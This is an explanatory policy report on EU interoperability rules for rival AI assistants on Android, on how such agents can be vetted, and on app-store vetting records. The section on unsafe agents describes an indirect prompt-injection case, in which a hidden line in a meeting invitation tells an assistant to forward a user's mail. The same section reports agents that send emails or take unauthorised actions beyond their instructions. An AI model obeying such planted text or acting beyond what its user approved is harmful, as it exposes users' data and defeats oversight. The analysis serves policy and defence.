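# Interoperability mandates and the vetting of untrusted AI agents

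## AI agents on other companies' platforms and why someone must vet them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for a user by taking actions, such as sending messages or operating apps. An AI assistant is an agent that the user uses directly on a phone or computer. Examples include Google's Gemini, Apple's Siri, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. ChatGPT and Claude run on phones whose operating systems belong to Google or Apple, so a competitor decides how much of the phone they can reach. EU competition law now limits that control. In July 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the law, ordered Google to give rival assistants access to Android functions that its own AI services use. Wider access makes an assistant more useful but also lets a bad one do more damage. Vetting is any check used to decide whether an agent may have such access, before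 or after it is admitted.

Rescheduling a meeting shows how much access an AI assistant needs. Suppose a colleague emails to say that Thursday at ten no longer works, and the user tells the assistant to find another time. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026), a commentary for Tech Policy Press, breaks the job into reading an email, checking a calendar and sending a reply. Each step involves others. The assistant has to search the inbox for the right message and work out from it who is coming. To find a gap, it has to read the calendar for the following days, including entries such as a medical appointment or a job interview. If one of the attendees answered in a chat app, it needs that conversation too. It then writes to several people in the user's name, moves the calendar entry, and perhaps spends money changing a train ticket.

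Even if the assistant never sends a message, it may disclose whatever it reads to the company that runs the model. That company is often neither the phone's maker nor the mailbox provider.

### How a phone contains an app

A phone normally prevents most of this. The *Application Sandbox* page of Android's technical documentation explains that Android gives every app its own user ID, as though each app were a different person with an account on a shared computer, and runs each app in its own process. The kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, enforces this separation, which is called a sandbox. By default, an app can't interact with other apps and can reach little of the system. If a torch app tries to read the mail app's data or dial a number without permission, the kernel blocks it because its user ID lacks the necessary privileges. On a properly configured phone, malicious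 software generally has to break the kernel's security to get out of the sandbox.

Permissions let an app reach data outside its sandbox. The app asks for a type of data, such as location, contacts or calendar entries, and the user agrees or refuses. If the data are inside another app, that app's maker can choose to share a defined part of them through an interface. Android's developer guidance warns against the cruder method of making an app's files readable to everyone, which has caused leaks and "confused deputy" flaws. In a confused deputy attack, which is an important concept for assistants, an attacker tricks a program into using a privilege that the attacker lacks.

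An ordinary app needs only a few kinds of access, which its developer knows in advance, but an assistant's needs depend on what the user asks for next. A calendar permission gives it access to the calendar, but no ordinary permission opens the inbox of another company's mail app. Either that company must build a connection for the assistant, or the operating system must provide the access. Because the operating system runs underneath all the apps, it can pass on what is on the screen, gather data from several apps in one place, or let the assistant operate an app by imitating the user's taps and typing (screen automation).

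*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, sorts the access an assistant needs to work well into four groups: the ways a user can call it up, data about the user's context, actions on the device, and the system's resources for running AI models. Context and actions are the two that require reaching outside the assistant's own sandbox, and the meeting task consists of both.

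### The outside agents of late 2026

Tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity on Android every day, all within the apps' sandboxes, according to *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026), a post by two of the people in charge of Android's security at Google. Worldwide use is far larger. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, although one person with several accounts or devices can count more than once (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*). The analytics firm Similarweb estimates that Claude received about 1.3 billion web visits in October 2026 (Voronoi, *Anthropic Claude Corporate Logins Up Another 14% in October*, 2026). Visits and weekly users aren't comparable, and neither figure shows how many people let the assistant act for them as well as answer questions.

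Two newer products are designed mainly to take actions for users. OpenAI launched Dots, a feature of ChatGPT, in September 2026. A Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on its own initiative, within the user's connected accounts (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). At first it required a subscription of $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI extended it to the $20 plan, and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example similar to the meeting task, in which a Dot notices a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps to rearrange the shifts. Dots can also sign in to websites with credentials from a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to give Dots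 their own email addresses, and that subscribers in the US can approve a Dot's purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet.

Meta's Muse is the main rival. Meta released it in the US and Canada on 8 September 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people there had set it up by 21 October, that a quarter of them used it daily, mostly for shopping, and that the average purchase came to more than $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Meta brought Muse to adults in the EU on 7 December. According to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026), users there decide separately what Muse can read in a connected account, whether Meta may use their conversations to improve its models, and whether a given email or purchase goes ahead.

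Dots and Muse get much of their access through online accounts, and the phone serves as little more than a screen. Muse even gives each user a virtual machine, a simulated computer (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, 2026). These agents can therefore already do much of the meeting task without help from Google or Apple, provided the mail and calendar services allow the connection. Online accounts don't give them access to what only the phone has: the chat app that offers no connection, the message on the screen at that moment, the microphone and the camera.

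### Three ways an agent can be unsafe

Both sides of the argument about access speak of "unsafe" agents, which can mean an agent from a dishonest provider, an honest agent that an attacker has hijacked, or an honest agent that makes mistakes or exceeds its instructions. A check that catches one of these can be useless against another.

A criminal posing as a software company could offer an assistant that really does rearrange meetings but also copies the inbox. Kleidermacher and Liderman argue that continuous, hidden access to microphones and screens is exactly what malware writers want. To guard against this, a reviewer can check who owns the company, whether a court could reach the company, and where the data go. Inspecting the software and its network traffic also helps. Testing how the agent performs helps much less, because a dishonest provider can make it behave well during the test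 and change it afterwards, which is easy when the model runs on the provider's own servers. Continued monitoring, with the power to withdraw access, is therefore more important than it is for a simple app. A milder problem, which Bologa observes, is that a company can keep data perfectly secure and still collect more than it needs, and checking the company's identity would not reveal this.

An attacker can turn even an honest provider's agent against its user through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the agent reads. The invitation to the rearranged meeting might contain a line, invisible to the user, that tells the assistant to forward last month's mail to an outside address. The model receives the user's request and the invitation together and may treat the invitation's text as part of the request. This is another case of the confused deputy, since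 the attacker has no access to the inbox but the assistant does. A background check on the provider would not reveal the weakness, because the provider has done nothing wrong. Examiners can find it by attacking the agent themselves. Bologa proposes such a test for this task, with a malicious invitation, an attempted transfer of data to an unapproved service and a calendar permission that the user has revoked. No test covers every attack, so the operating system must also enforce limits while the agent runs, to contain some of what the examiners missed.

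An agent can also do harm without an attacker or any bad intent. It might pick the wrong Anna from the contacts, or send a reply that the user wanted to read first. Bologa cites a researcher who wrote in *Nature* that ChatGPT had sent emails from their account without explicit permission, after the instruction "continue". She also cites a cybersecurity evaluation in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately weakened the safeguards for the test and identified no real-world harm. Bologa accepts that this does not establish how an ordinary phone assistant behaves, but it makes it hard to assume that a capable agent will stay within its task just because its provider is respectable. Repeated trials of everyday tasks, including some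 with vague instructions, can catch such failures. Asking the user to confirm before the agent sends or buys anything can also catch them, if the user actually reads the request.

The three cases look the same to the person who receives an email the user never meant to send. Telling them apart requires records of what the agent read and did, and only the provider and the owner of the operating system have those records.

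Fraud and manipulation can occur in any of the three. Fraud means deceiving a person to obtain money, data or access. Manipulation is broader and means using concealment, pressure or misplaced trust to steer a person towards something they would not have chosen if they had seen the matter clearly. It may involve no false statement and break no law. Both terms apply to people, while an attacker who misleads an agent is hijacking it. For example, Osmonbekov reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps to complete a sale. The fee is not in itself fraud or manipulation, but an assistant that presented the shop paying the highest fee as the best buy would be manipulating its user. An assistant that took payment for goods that don't exist would be committing fraud.

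The size of the risk is less certain than Google's figures suggest. Kleidermacher and Liderman cite a Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimate that people lost $442 billion to scams in a single year, and an FBI count of more than 22,000 AI-related complaints, with losses of nearly $893 million. They also put annual scam losses at roughly 1% of the world's GDP, but $442 billion is less than half of that. These totals cover fraud in general and criminals who use generative AI to write scripts or fake a voice, not fraud committed through an assistant's access to a phone. They are good evidence that criminals would try to exploit such access, but weak evidence of how often they would succeed.

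### The platform owner's conflict of interest

Google is a gatekeeper under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022, which means that the European Commission has designated it because it controls an important platform. PPC Land, a trade news site, dates the designation to 6 September 2023 and counts eight services, including Android and the Google Play store. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on it has few other ways to reach them. As a gatekeeper, Google must give developers free and effective interoperability with the features that Android controls, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page. This means that outside products can use the functions available to Google's own. The decision of 16 July 2026 applies this duty to 11 features relevant to AI services. It carries no fine, and Google has appealed against it to the EU's General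 Court.

Google also sells Gemini, which competes with the assistants that would gain from the decision. Its security staff nonetheless have a serious argument for keeping control of admission. Kleidermacher and Liderman write that Google and the device makers hold the threat intelligence and the system-level telemetry, the technical data that phones send back about what their software is doing. Google can detect a pattern of abuse across very many phones and cut it off, while an outside examiner sees an agent only during a test. They also argue that users hold Google and the device makers responsible for their phones' safety, and that third parties lack the same incentive to protect them. They would accept outside assessments as advice, but want approval, suspension and revocation to stay with Google and the device makers.

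Others worry about letting the platform owner do the vetting. Bologa cites George Colville of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, as arguing that established platforms have a commercial interest in portraying openness as dangerous. *Keeping the Gate* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026), a legal analysis of the Android decision, warns that letting the gatekeeper control certification restores a discretion that the Commission's earlier draft had ruled out. If Google admits an unsafe assistant, its users suffer and Google takes much of the blame. If it turns away a safe one, the rival and the people who would have preferred it lose out, and Gemini has one fewer competitor. Even an honest engineer would therefore have reason to be stricter than the risk warrants, and outsiders without the telemetry would struggle to show that the engineer was wrong.

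Google's warnings may still be true. Bologa wants regulators to test a security objection in a way that could either confirm or reject it, and to examine the safeguards Google applies to its own assistant when they do. That seems right, but it requires someone with the technical means to run the test and some independence from the outcome.

### Who could do the vetting

Several parties could decide whether an outside agent gets in, and most of them already do some of the work:

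- The platform owner, such as Google for Android, can set conditions, examine agents against them and withdraw access later.
- The device maker can do the same for its own phones. Kleidermacher and Liderman describe this as current practice: Android manufacturers build in assistants from AI developers that they have vetted themselves.
- The state can examine agents directly or set the rules for others to apply. The Commission's AI Office has already sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies under the EU's AI Act, Bologa reports.
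- An independent body, such as a testing laboratory, can certify agents for a fee or under public mandate. The Android decision provides for approved certifiers alongside Google.
- The user can judge, through permissions and approvals. Under the Android decision users can also waive certification for a particular service on their own phone, an option that Google expects scammers to exploit.

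## The EU duty to open a platform and its exception for integrity

In the EU, Google and Apple need a legal ground to block an outside assistant from phone functions that their own assistants use. Article 6(7) of the *Digital Markets Act* (2022) sets out the duty to open a platform and a one-sentence exception to it. Much of the European dispute about vetting AI agents is over the meaning of that exception, especially the word "integrity".

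### Who must open what, and to whom

The duty applies to a gatekeeper whose operating system or virtual assistant the Commission has listed in a designation decision. The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a platform with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanied the first three-yearly review of the law, only three companies owed the Article 6(7) duty in April 2026: Apple for iOS and iPadOS, Google's parent Alphabet for Android, and Microsoft for Windows. The Commission had not listed any virtual assistant, including Gemini, so Google's duty to rival assistants comes from its control of Android.

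The article entitles "providers of services and providers of hardware" to access free of charge. It sets no condition on their size or business model, so a three-person start-up with an assistant qualifies as much as OpenAI does.

The gatekeeper must give outsiders access to the same hardware and software features that its own services and devices have, where those features are accessed or controlled through the operating system. If Gemini can read what is on the screen, Google must let rival assistants read it too, but it would not have to build that function for them if no Google service had it. The article also covers features that the gatekeeper uses for services offered alongside its platform, whether or not those features are part of the operating system. Google would therefore gain little by moving a function out of Android and into a separate app.

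Interoperability must be "effective", which sets a standard of equality. In March 2025, the European Commission spelled out what this means for Apple in a decision about watches, headphones and other devices that connect to an iPhone. The Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025) lists nine features, including notifications, file transfer and automatic pairing. Apple must give other companies interoperability solutions that work as well as its own, without more cumbersome settings or extra friction for the user. It must also document the programming interfaces properly and share new functions of these features as soon as its own products get them.

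One of the nine features, the sharing of Wi-Fi networks, shows how equal treatment applies to sensitive data. An iPhone can send its saved networks, including passwords, to another Apple device so that the user doesn't have to retype them. Apple must now allow this for other makers' devices, with the same user controls and permissions as for its own. So Apple may ask for the user's consent before sharing the passwords with a rival's headset if it also asks before sharing them with an Apple headset.

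All three companies have a form for developers to request access. Apple received 102 requests between 9 May and 31 December 2025, and Alphabet's public portal showed 57 by mid-March 2026. According to the companies' 2026 compliance reports, Apple had released solutions in response to 22 requests, Microsoft to seven and Alphabet to none. These counts are a poor measure of compliance because some requests may be unfounded or duplicates, but they do show that developers can't rely on the form alone to get access.

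### How the Commission turns the duty into instructions

Article 8(2) lets the Commission specify what a gatekeeper must do. The Commission opens proceedings, sends the gatekeeper preliminary findings within three months, publishes a summary so that outsiders can comment, and adopts a decision within six months of opening. The measures must be effective and proportionate in the gatekeeper's circumstances. The decision binds the gatekeeper, and the Commission can adopt it without finding that anyone broke the law.

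In Apple's case, the Commission opened proceedings on 19 September 2024, sent its findings on 18 December and received 63 outside contributions on the connected devices. It adopted two decisions on 19 March 2025, one on these devices and one on how Apple handles requests for access. The European Commission's press release, *Commission provides guidance under Digital Markets Act* (2025), described the decisions as assisting Apple in its compliance. Apple sued to annul both.

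The Commission can reopen a specification if the facts change materially, if it relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the measures do not work. This could matter more for AI agents than for headphones, because the abilities of agents and the attacks on them can change considerably between a decision and the gatekeeper's compliance deadline.

### The exception, word by word

The exception lets a gatekeeper restrict access in order to protect the "integrity" of its operating system, virtual assistant, hardware or software features. Any such restriction must be "strictly necessary and proportionate" and "duly justified by the gatekeeper".

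A measure is strictly necessary only if nothing milder would give the same protection. Open Web Advocacy's *Balancing security and fair competition* draws this conclusion from the text and argues for less restrictive security measures wherever possible. For example, an assistant might send messages the user never approved. If a confirmation prompt is enough to control that risk, Google may require the prompt but may not ban outside assistants from sending messages.

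A measure must also be proportionate, which means weighing the protection gained against the access lost. Even the only way to remove a risk can fail this test if the risk is small and the measure shuts out every competitor. How the gatekeeper treats its own product is useful evidence of both necessity and proportionality. For example, Google would find it hard to call a check strictly necessary for ChatGPT if Gemini did the same job without it.

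Because a restriction must be "duly justified by the gatekeeper", Google has to show that it is needed, and a rival doesn't first have to prove that its assistant is safe. Article 8(1) likewise obliges the gatekeeper to "ensure and demonstrate" compliance. Putting the burden on Google seems sensible, because it holds the telemetry from Android phones and its rivals do not. But when a kind of access is new, even an honest gatekeeper may be unable to document a danger before it has harmed someone.

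"Integrity" is the hardest of the terms to interpret. It is not among the 33 definitions in Article 2 of the DMA. In computing, the word usually means that a system works as designed, without unauthorised changes. The exception refers to the integrity of the gatekeeper's own system and features, and does not mention the user's bank balance or other companies' apps.

The assistant that rearranges a meeting would plainly compromise Android's integrity if it exploited a flaw to alter the kernel. If a dishonest provider used it to copy the inbox through Android's interface for reading mail, every part of Android would still work as designed. Indirect prompt injection falls between these cases. A hijacked assistant that forwards the user's mail has not changed the operating system, but Google could argue that the separation between apps is part of Android, and that an attacker who tricks a privileged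 assistant into moving data across it has defeated that part. The wording of Article 6(7) leaves open whether this reasonable argument is correct.

### Where the DMA does mention security and privacy

Article 6(4) gives users the right to install apps and app stores from outside the gatekeeper's own store. Someone who downloads an assistant from its maker's website relies on Article 6(4) to install it, while the maker relies on Article 6(7) for access to the phone's functions. Article 6(4) has its own integrity exception, which also requires measures to be strictly necessary, proportionate and justified. A further paragraph, which has no equivalent in Article 6(7), allows "measures and settings other than default settings" that enable users to protect their security against outside apps. A gatekeeper can therefore offer users a protective setting but cannot turn it on by default.

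Lawmakers had reason to worry about defaults, because a few extra screens can keep many people away from a rival. According to the European Commission's review, the games company Epic reported that 65% of users who began installing its app store on an Apple device gave up before Apple simplified the steps in July 2025, and 25% did afterwards. In April 2025 the Commission had reached the preliminary view that Apple was breaching Article 6(4), partly by making installation too burdensome and confusing. That case was still open in March 2026. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, argues more broadly in its *Complaint against Apple Digital Markets Act* (2025) that Apple's control over app distribution is neither strictly necessary nor proportionate.

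Article 7 sets separate rules for messaging services such as WhatsApp. It obliges a gatekeeper to let other messaging services exchange messages with its own. Its exception is wider than the integrity exception for platforms, since it lets the gatekeeper protect the "integrity, security and privacy" of its services. The same tests of strict necessity, proportionality and justification apply.

The two additional nouns could decide a case. A company might keep readable copies of its users' messages on badly protected servers. If it asked to connect to WhatsApp, Meta could object that the connection would endanger the privacy of WhatsApp's service, even though WhatsApp's software would still work perfectly. Meta would still have to show that refusing was strictly necessary. If the same company offered an assistant and asked for access to Android, Google would have to show a danger to Android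 itself, on a narrow reading of Article 6(7).

Apple wants lawmakers to remove this difference. In its submission on the review of the DMA, it called for the repeal or complete overhaul of Article 6(7) and for a general proportionality test that would oblige the Commission to consider users' safety, security and privacy alongside integrity.

Article 8(1) also protects security and privacy, by requiring the gatekeeper to ensure that the way it opens its platform complies with other law. This includes in particular the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the rules on confidential communications, consumer protection, product safety and cyber security legislation, which now includes the Cyber Resilience Act. Google therefore can't use the DMA as an excuse for opening Android in a way that breaks data protection law. But Google did not write these rules, and a court can apply them, so Article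 8(1) does not let Google refuse access based on its own opinion of a rival's data handling. The boundary between the DMA and the GDPR is unsettled enough that the Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, are drafting joint guidance on the two laws.

### The Commission's reading in the Apple case

Apple argued that opening its connectivity features would put iPhone users' security and privacy at risk, but the Commission was not persuaded. Crofts (2025) reported in *Apple’s EU interoperability order founded on narrow view of ecosystem ‘integrity’*, for the news service MLex, that officials held that integrity has to be objective and that Apple's subjective "trust" in other companies was not enough.

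In paragraphs 102 and 103 of the decision, which Wolters Kluwer quotes, the Commission separated integrity from security and privacy. It relied on the drafting history, in which lawmakers considered cyber security and the protection of users' data as justifications and "ultimately rejected" them. Article 7 supports this reading, since the same lawmakers named integrity, security and privacy there but only integrity in Article 6(7).

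Still, integrity and security overlap. If attackers can bypass an operating system's permission checks, the system is neither secure nor working as designed. The Commission's distinction is a convincing reason to reject refusals based only on what a rival might do with data it has properly received, but it would be a much weaker reason to ignore evidence of an attack on the system just because engineers classify that evidence as "security".

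According to paragraphs 112 and 113 of the decision, a gatekeeper can't justify a measure by arguing that third parties can't be trusted because they are not the gatekeeper. The Commission reasoned that trust is a subjective assessment that the gatekeeper alone controls and nobody else can verify. It insisted on verification because without it the gatekeeper "retains broad discretion to abuse its power" (paragraph 122).

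The Commission therefore considers that a gatekeeper may not choose who benefits. It found that Article 6(7) does not limit beneficiaries, apps, products or use cases, as long as Apple itself uses the feature or has it available (paragraph 603). It also said that the choice of beneficiaries "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper" (paragraph 75), and held that the law does not require an individual examination of each third party's circumstances (paragraph 66). It was concerned that such examinations would bring back the case-by-case inquiries into effects on competition that lawmakers had deliberately left out of the DMA.

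Under this reasoning, a gatekeeper can easily justify a technical condition that applies to everyone and that an outsider can check, such as encrypting a connection. It might also be able to justify testing how often an agent obeys planted instructions, if it published the method and tested its own agent the same way. It would find it much harder to justify checking who owns a company, whether a court could reach it and whether it has behaved well before. These background checks are the most likely to expose a dishonest provider, but they examine an individual third party, and the result can easily become a judgment about whether to trust it.

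The Commission took this position when writing about accessories. A headset that receives Wi-Fi passwords can do harm, but it can't answer emails or buy train tickets as an AI agent can. In the Android decision of July 2026, the Commission let Google require certification for five functions, which is hard to reconcile with paragraph 66.

### Apple's challenge in court

Apple has challenged Article 6(7) itself as well as the Commission's use of it. In November 2023 it asked the EU's General Court to declare the article inapplicable to iOS. According to FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026), Apple argued that the duty was disproportionate under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and interfered with its right to property. FSFE is a free-software organisation that intervened on the Commission's side.

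The EU General Court rejected this claim as inadmissible on 8 July 2026, without deciding whether it was right. Apple was challenging the decision that designated it as a gatekeeper. According to the *Judgment of the General Court* (2026), a company that challenges a decision may also attack the general law behind it, but only if that law is the decision's legal basis or has a direct legal connection with it. The Commission had designated Apple under Article 3, which sets the conditions for being a gatekeeper. Its reasoning did not rely on Article 6(7), which sets out what a gatekeeper must do after designation. Designation triggers the Article 6(7) duty, but the court did not consider that link close enough.

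Apple had objected that it would then have to wait until the Commission accused it of infringement. The court answered that a specification decision applies Article 6(7) without a finding of infringement, and that a gatekeeper can contest the article when it challenges such a decision.

The July judgment did not settle whether Article 6(7) is a lawful interference with property or whether the European Commission reads "integrity" correctly. FSFE presented the judgment as the failure of Apple's attack on interoperability. That is true of this lawsuit, but the court also pointed to actions against the specification decisions. Apple had already challenged both of its decisions on 30 May 2025, in cases T-354/25 and T-359/25, which were still pending when the Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) appeared in May 2026. Google, which is challenging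 its own specification decision, can use the same route.

Apple has been carrying out the measures in the meantime. Developers could test the new pairing and notification features in a trial version of iOS from December 2025.

### Whether the DMA covers AI agents

An AI agent can come under the DMA as a beneficiary of the duty, as part of a platform the Commission has already designated, or as a gatekeeper's platform in its own right, and only the third of these is seriously disputed.

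Article 6(7) protects providers of services, so it covers an outside assistant on Android. Bostoen and Krämer (2025) therefore see no significant gap in the law where a platform owner shuts out rival agents. The mobile operating system is the most likely place for this to happen, and the Commission has designated the ones that matter. They expect the greater difficulty to be technical, because an agent has to be deeply integrated with the operating system to work well. Their report, *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, was written for the think tank CERRE and had support or input from Meta, Qualcomm and several regulators.

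Article 6(7) gives a beneficiary rights but no duties. It doesn't require OpenAI or a start-up to make its assistant resistant to prompt injection or to limit the data it collects. Any such requirement has to come from other law, or from conditions the gatekeeper can justify under the exception.

An agent built into a designated service also raises few problems. Göhsl (2025), in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, for example, treats Meta AI inside Facebook and WhatsApp as part of those services and subject to the same rules.

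A standalone agent is harder to classify under the DMA, which applies only to ten listed kinds of "core platform service". The most obvious category is the "virtual assistant", which the law defines as software that processes demands, tasks or questions and, on that basis, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". Bostoen and Krämer think this definition is broad enough to cover AI agents, although its drafters had voice assistants in mind.

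Göhsl disagrees, based on his reading of the word "access". His main example is a shopping agent that visits retailers' websites and concludes a contract for the user. For virtual assistants, the annex to the DMA counts as business users only developers who offered an application for the assistant or made their existing software accessible through it. For web browsers, it also counts businesses whose websites users merely visited. Göhsl infers that visiting a website is not "access to services" as the term applies to virtual assistants. The shopping agent performs a task itself and doesn't open another service to the user. He finds that it isn't an intermediation service like an online marketplace either, because it needs no contract with the retailers, and that it isn't a browser, because the user doesn't interact with the web pages.

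Bostoen and Krämer concede part of this. They call the annex restrictive, since an agent may use an app whose developer has done nothing to enable it, and they recommend that the Commission amend it. Göhsl's objection is also weaker for phone assistants that need Android's deeper functions than for shopping agents that work alone on the open web. When a calendar's developer builds a connection so that an assistant can move appointments, the developer has made existing software accessible through the assistant, as the annex describes.

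If neither the definition nor the annex can be read broadly enough, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the law, which is slow. The Commission can't add a new kind of core platform service by itself. Göhsl proposes either a general definition of core platform services or a power for the Commission to extend the list. In the 2026 review, the Commission said it would monitor whether certain AI services should be designated as virtual assistants and whether it needs a market investigation into adding AI services as a new category. It did not commit to either of Göhsl's proposals.

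Designation would give the provider of a successful agent the same duty that Google has now. If the Commission designated ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, OpenAI would have to give outside services free and effective access to the features that its own services use through ChatGPT. It could restrict that access only to protect the integrity of its system, and it would have to justify every restriction.

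## How app stores vet software and what sideloading did to security

Google and Apple were vetting apps long before anyone asked them to admit AI agents, and part of that record is public. They check every app in their own stores, but their control over apps from elsewhere has varied. Android has long allowed sideloading, which means installing an app from outside the platform owner's store. Apple first let iPhone users install apps from other companies' stores in March 2024, in the EU, where Article 6(4) of the DMA required it.

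### Checks before an app reaches the phone

A store can begin by verifying the developer's identity. Google has likened this to an ID check at an airport, a comparison that Bayton (2025) repeats in a commentary on the policy. The comparison is fair because verifying the developer's identity doesn't involve inspecting the app. The developer shows identity documents and registers the cryptographic key that signs the app. Android accepts an update only if it has the same package name and signing key as the installed version, as Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge explain in *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020). An attacker therefore can't replace another developer's mail app with a doctored update without first stealing the key.

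Checking a developer's identity is of limited use if the developer can publish under several names. Kotzias and colleagues found one maker of unwanted apps using at least six Google Play developer accounts under different names, so if Google removed one account's apps, the others could stay. An identity check also fails when an honest developer passes on someone else's malware. CamScanner, a document scanner on Google Play, carried malicious code that its makers said came from another company's advertising kit. Kotzias and colleagues found the same malware family, Necro, on 680,000 of the 12 million devices they studied.

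Automated scanning examines the app itself. Google says it runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes and keeps rechecking apps after publication. Scanners typically compare an app's code with known malware and look at the permissions it requests, so a torch app that requests access to text messages stands out. In 2025 Google prevented more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data.

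Scanning works best on known malware, so malware makers have a reason to keep altering their files. Kotzias and colleagues counted 17,466 versions of the app for one small store and saw this as a possible attempt to evade detection. A more basic weakness is that a scan covers only the file the developer submits. An app that passes the scan can download harmful code a week later, or contain a harmful function that stays off until the developer's server turns it on.

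Human reviewers can judge whether an app does what its listing promises, which is hard to express as a rule for a scanner. Google's reviewers now use generative AI models to find complicated malicious patterns faster. But a reviewer tries one version for a short time, and a dishonest developer may be able to recognise the reviewer's account or location and show something harmless. Google reports that in 2025 it kept 1.75 million apps off Google Play for breaking its policies and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. Those numbers measure effort, but to judge accuracy, an outsider would need to know how many harmful apps got through and how many harmless ones Google refused.

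Notarisation is the baseline check that Apple applies even to apps it does not sell. Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* describes automated checks and human review for known malware and other security threats. According to MacRumors' *This is How Notarization Will Work for iOS Apps* (2024), the malware scan is automatic, while people check that the app works as advertised. The app may not download executable code, read data outside its own container or send private data without the user's knowledge. Apple then encrypts and signs the app, and a second check follows at installation. The standard is lower than for the App Store. MacRumors' *Apple Does Deep Dive Into Security Protections and Risks* (2024) reports that notarisation screens for "egregious fraud", so apps that are merely overpriced or misleading may still pass.

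The ban on downloading code blocks an obvious way to change an app after approval. But an app can still change a great deal without new code, because much of what it shows depends on data from the developer's server. A notarised shopping app could replace a legitimate payment page with a fraudulent one without any change to the file Apple approved.

### Checks on the phone and removal

Google's Play Protect continues to check apps on the phone. Kleidermacher (2025) explains in *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* that it checks every app before installation, whatever the source, and runs a real-time scan on any app it has not encountered before. It searches files for patterns of text or code typical of known malware families. On some newer phones it also monitors running apps and warns the user if one hides or changes its icon, which makes the app harder to find and delete.

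Android also blocks some risky steps during calls with anyone who isn't in the user's contacts, because scammers often talk victims through these steps. During such a call, the user can't turn off Play Protect, sideload an app for the first time or grant an app accessibility permissions. These permissions let an app read and operate the screen. They exist to help people with disabilities, but malware uses them to get at banking details. An AI assistant that relies on screen automation needs much the same access, so a request that would expose a torch app as malicious is normal for an assistant.

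Another rule automatically blocks an installation if the app comes from a source such as a browser or messaging app and requests a permission that fraudsters often abuse. Google says this rule stopped 266 million attempted installations in 2025, involving 872,000 different apps. Some of those apps may have been harmless, because the rule blocks any app with that combination of source and permission.

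Play Protect keeps running after an app is approved, so it can catch one that becomes malicious later, but it can't follow data to the developer's servers. If a user has let an app read their inbox, the traffic from the phone looks the same whether the developer deletes the messages or sells them.

As a last resort, a store can stop offering an app, and the owner of the operating system can disable copies already on people's phones. Kotzias and colleagues found that the security software in their study had to ask users to uninstall a bad app, and that it couldn't uninstall apps that were part of the phone's system software. They also found that nearly 5% of unwanted installations came from restoring backups or copying apps from an old phone to a new one, so an unwanted app could reappear on its owner's next phone. Removing an app doesn't undo a password theft or a payment that has already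 happened.

### How much riskier sideloaded apps are

Kotzias and colleagues also compared sources of apps, using data collected from 12 million devices between June and September 2019. The devices' owners used a large security company's software and had agreed to share data. The researchers called an app unwanted if at least four antivirus programs flagged it, so the category includes aggressive advertising software as well as malware. Over the four months, 18% of the devices encountered an unwanted app. For 412 million installations, the researchers could identify the program that installed the app, such as Google Play, another store or a browser.

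| Source | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Share of the source's distinct app files that were unwanted | Risk per install (Google Play = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% | 1 |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% | 2.4 |
| Backups and phone copying | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 3.1 |
| Package installers (mostly files opened by hand) | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% | about 20 |
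| Phone makers' and carriers' own apps | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% | about 20 |
| Browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% | – |

The first three columns of figures come from Kotzias and colleagues. The last column is the ratio of each source's share of unwanted installs to its share of all installs, divided by Google Play's ratio of 0.77.

Google Play had a much lower rate of unwanted installs than other stores but still delivered two-thirds of them, because people got nearly nine in ten of their apps there. The rate is useful to someone deciding where to download an app, but a regulator who wants to reduce total harm also needs to know each store's share of unwanted installs. Closing every other app store would have prevented at most about a tenth of unwanted installs, even if none of their customers had found the same apps elsewhere.

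Kotzias and colleagues emphasise that, among distinct app files, unwanted ones were about five times as common in other stores as on Google Play. Per installation the ratio is only 2.4, because this measure gives popular files more weight than files that hardly anyone installs. The worst sources per installation were files that users opened by hand and apps that phone makers or carriers had preinstalled. The high rate among preinstalled apps is hard to square with the view that device makers naturally protect security. Kotzias and colleagues think advertising deals probably explain that rate.

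Other stores also differed greatly from one another. Amazon's had an unwanted rate of 0.7%, nearly as low as Google's, and Vivo's had a rate of 0.9%. Huawei's rate was 11.7%, and the Iranian store Bazaar's was 10.5%. Amazon does not own Android, so its result suggests that an outsider can keep unwanted apps out of a store about as well as the platform owner does.

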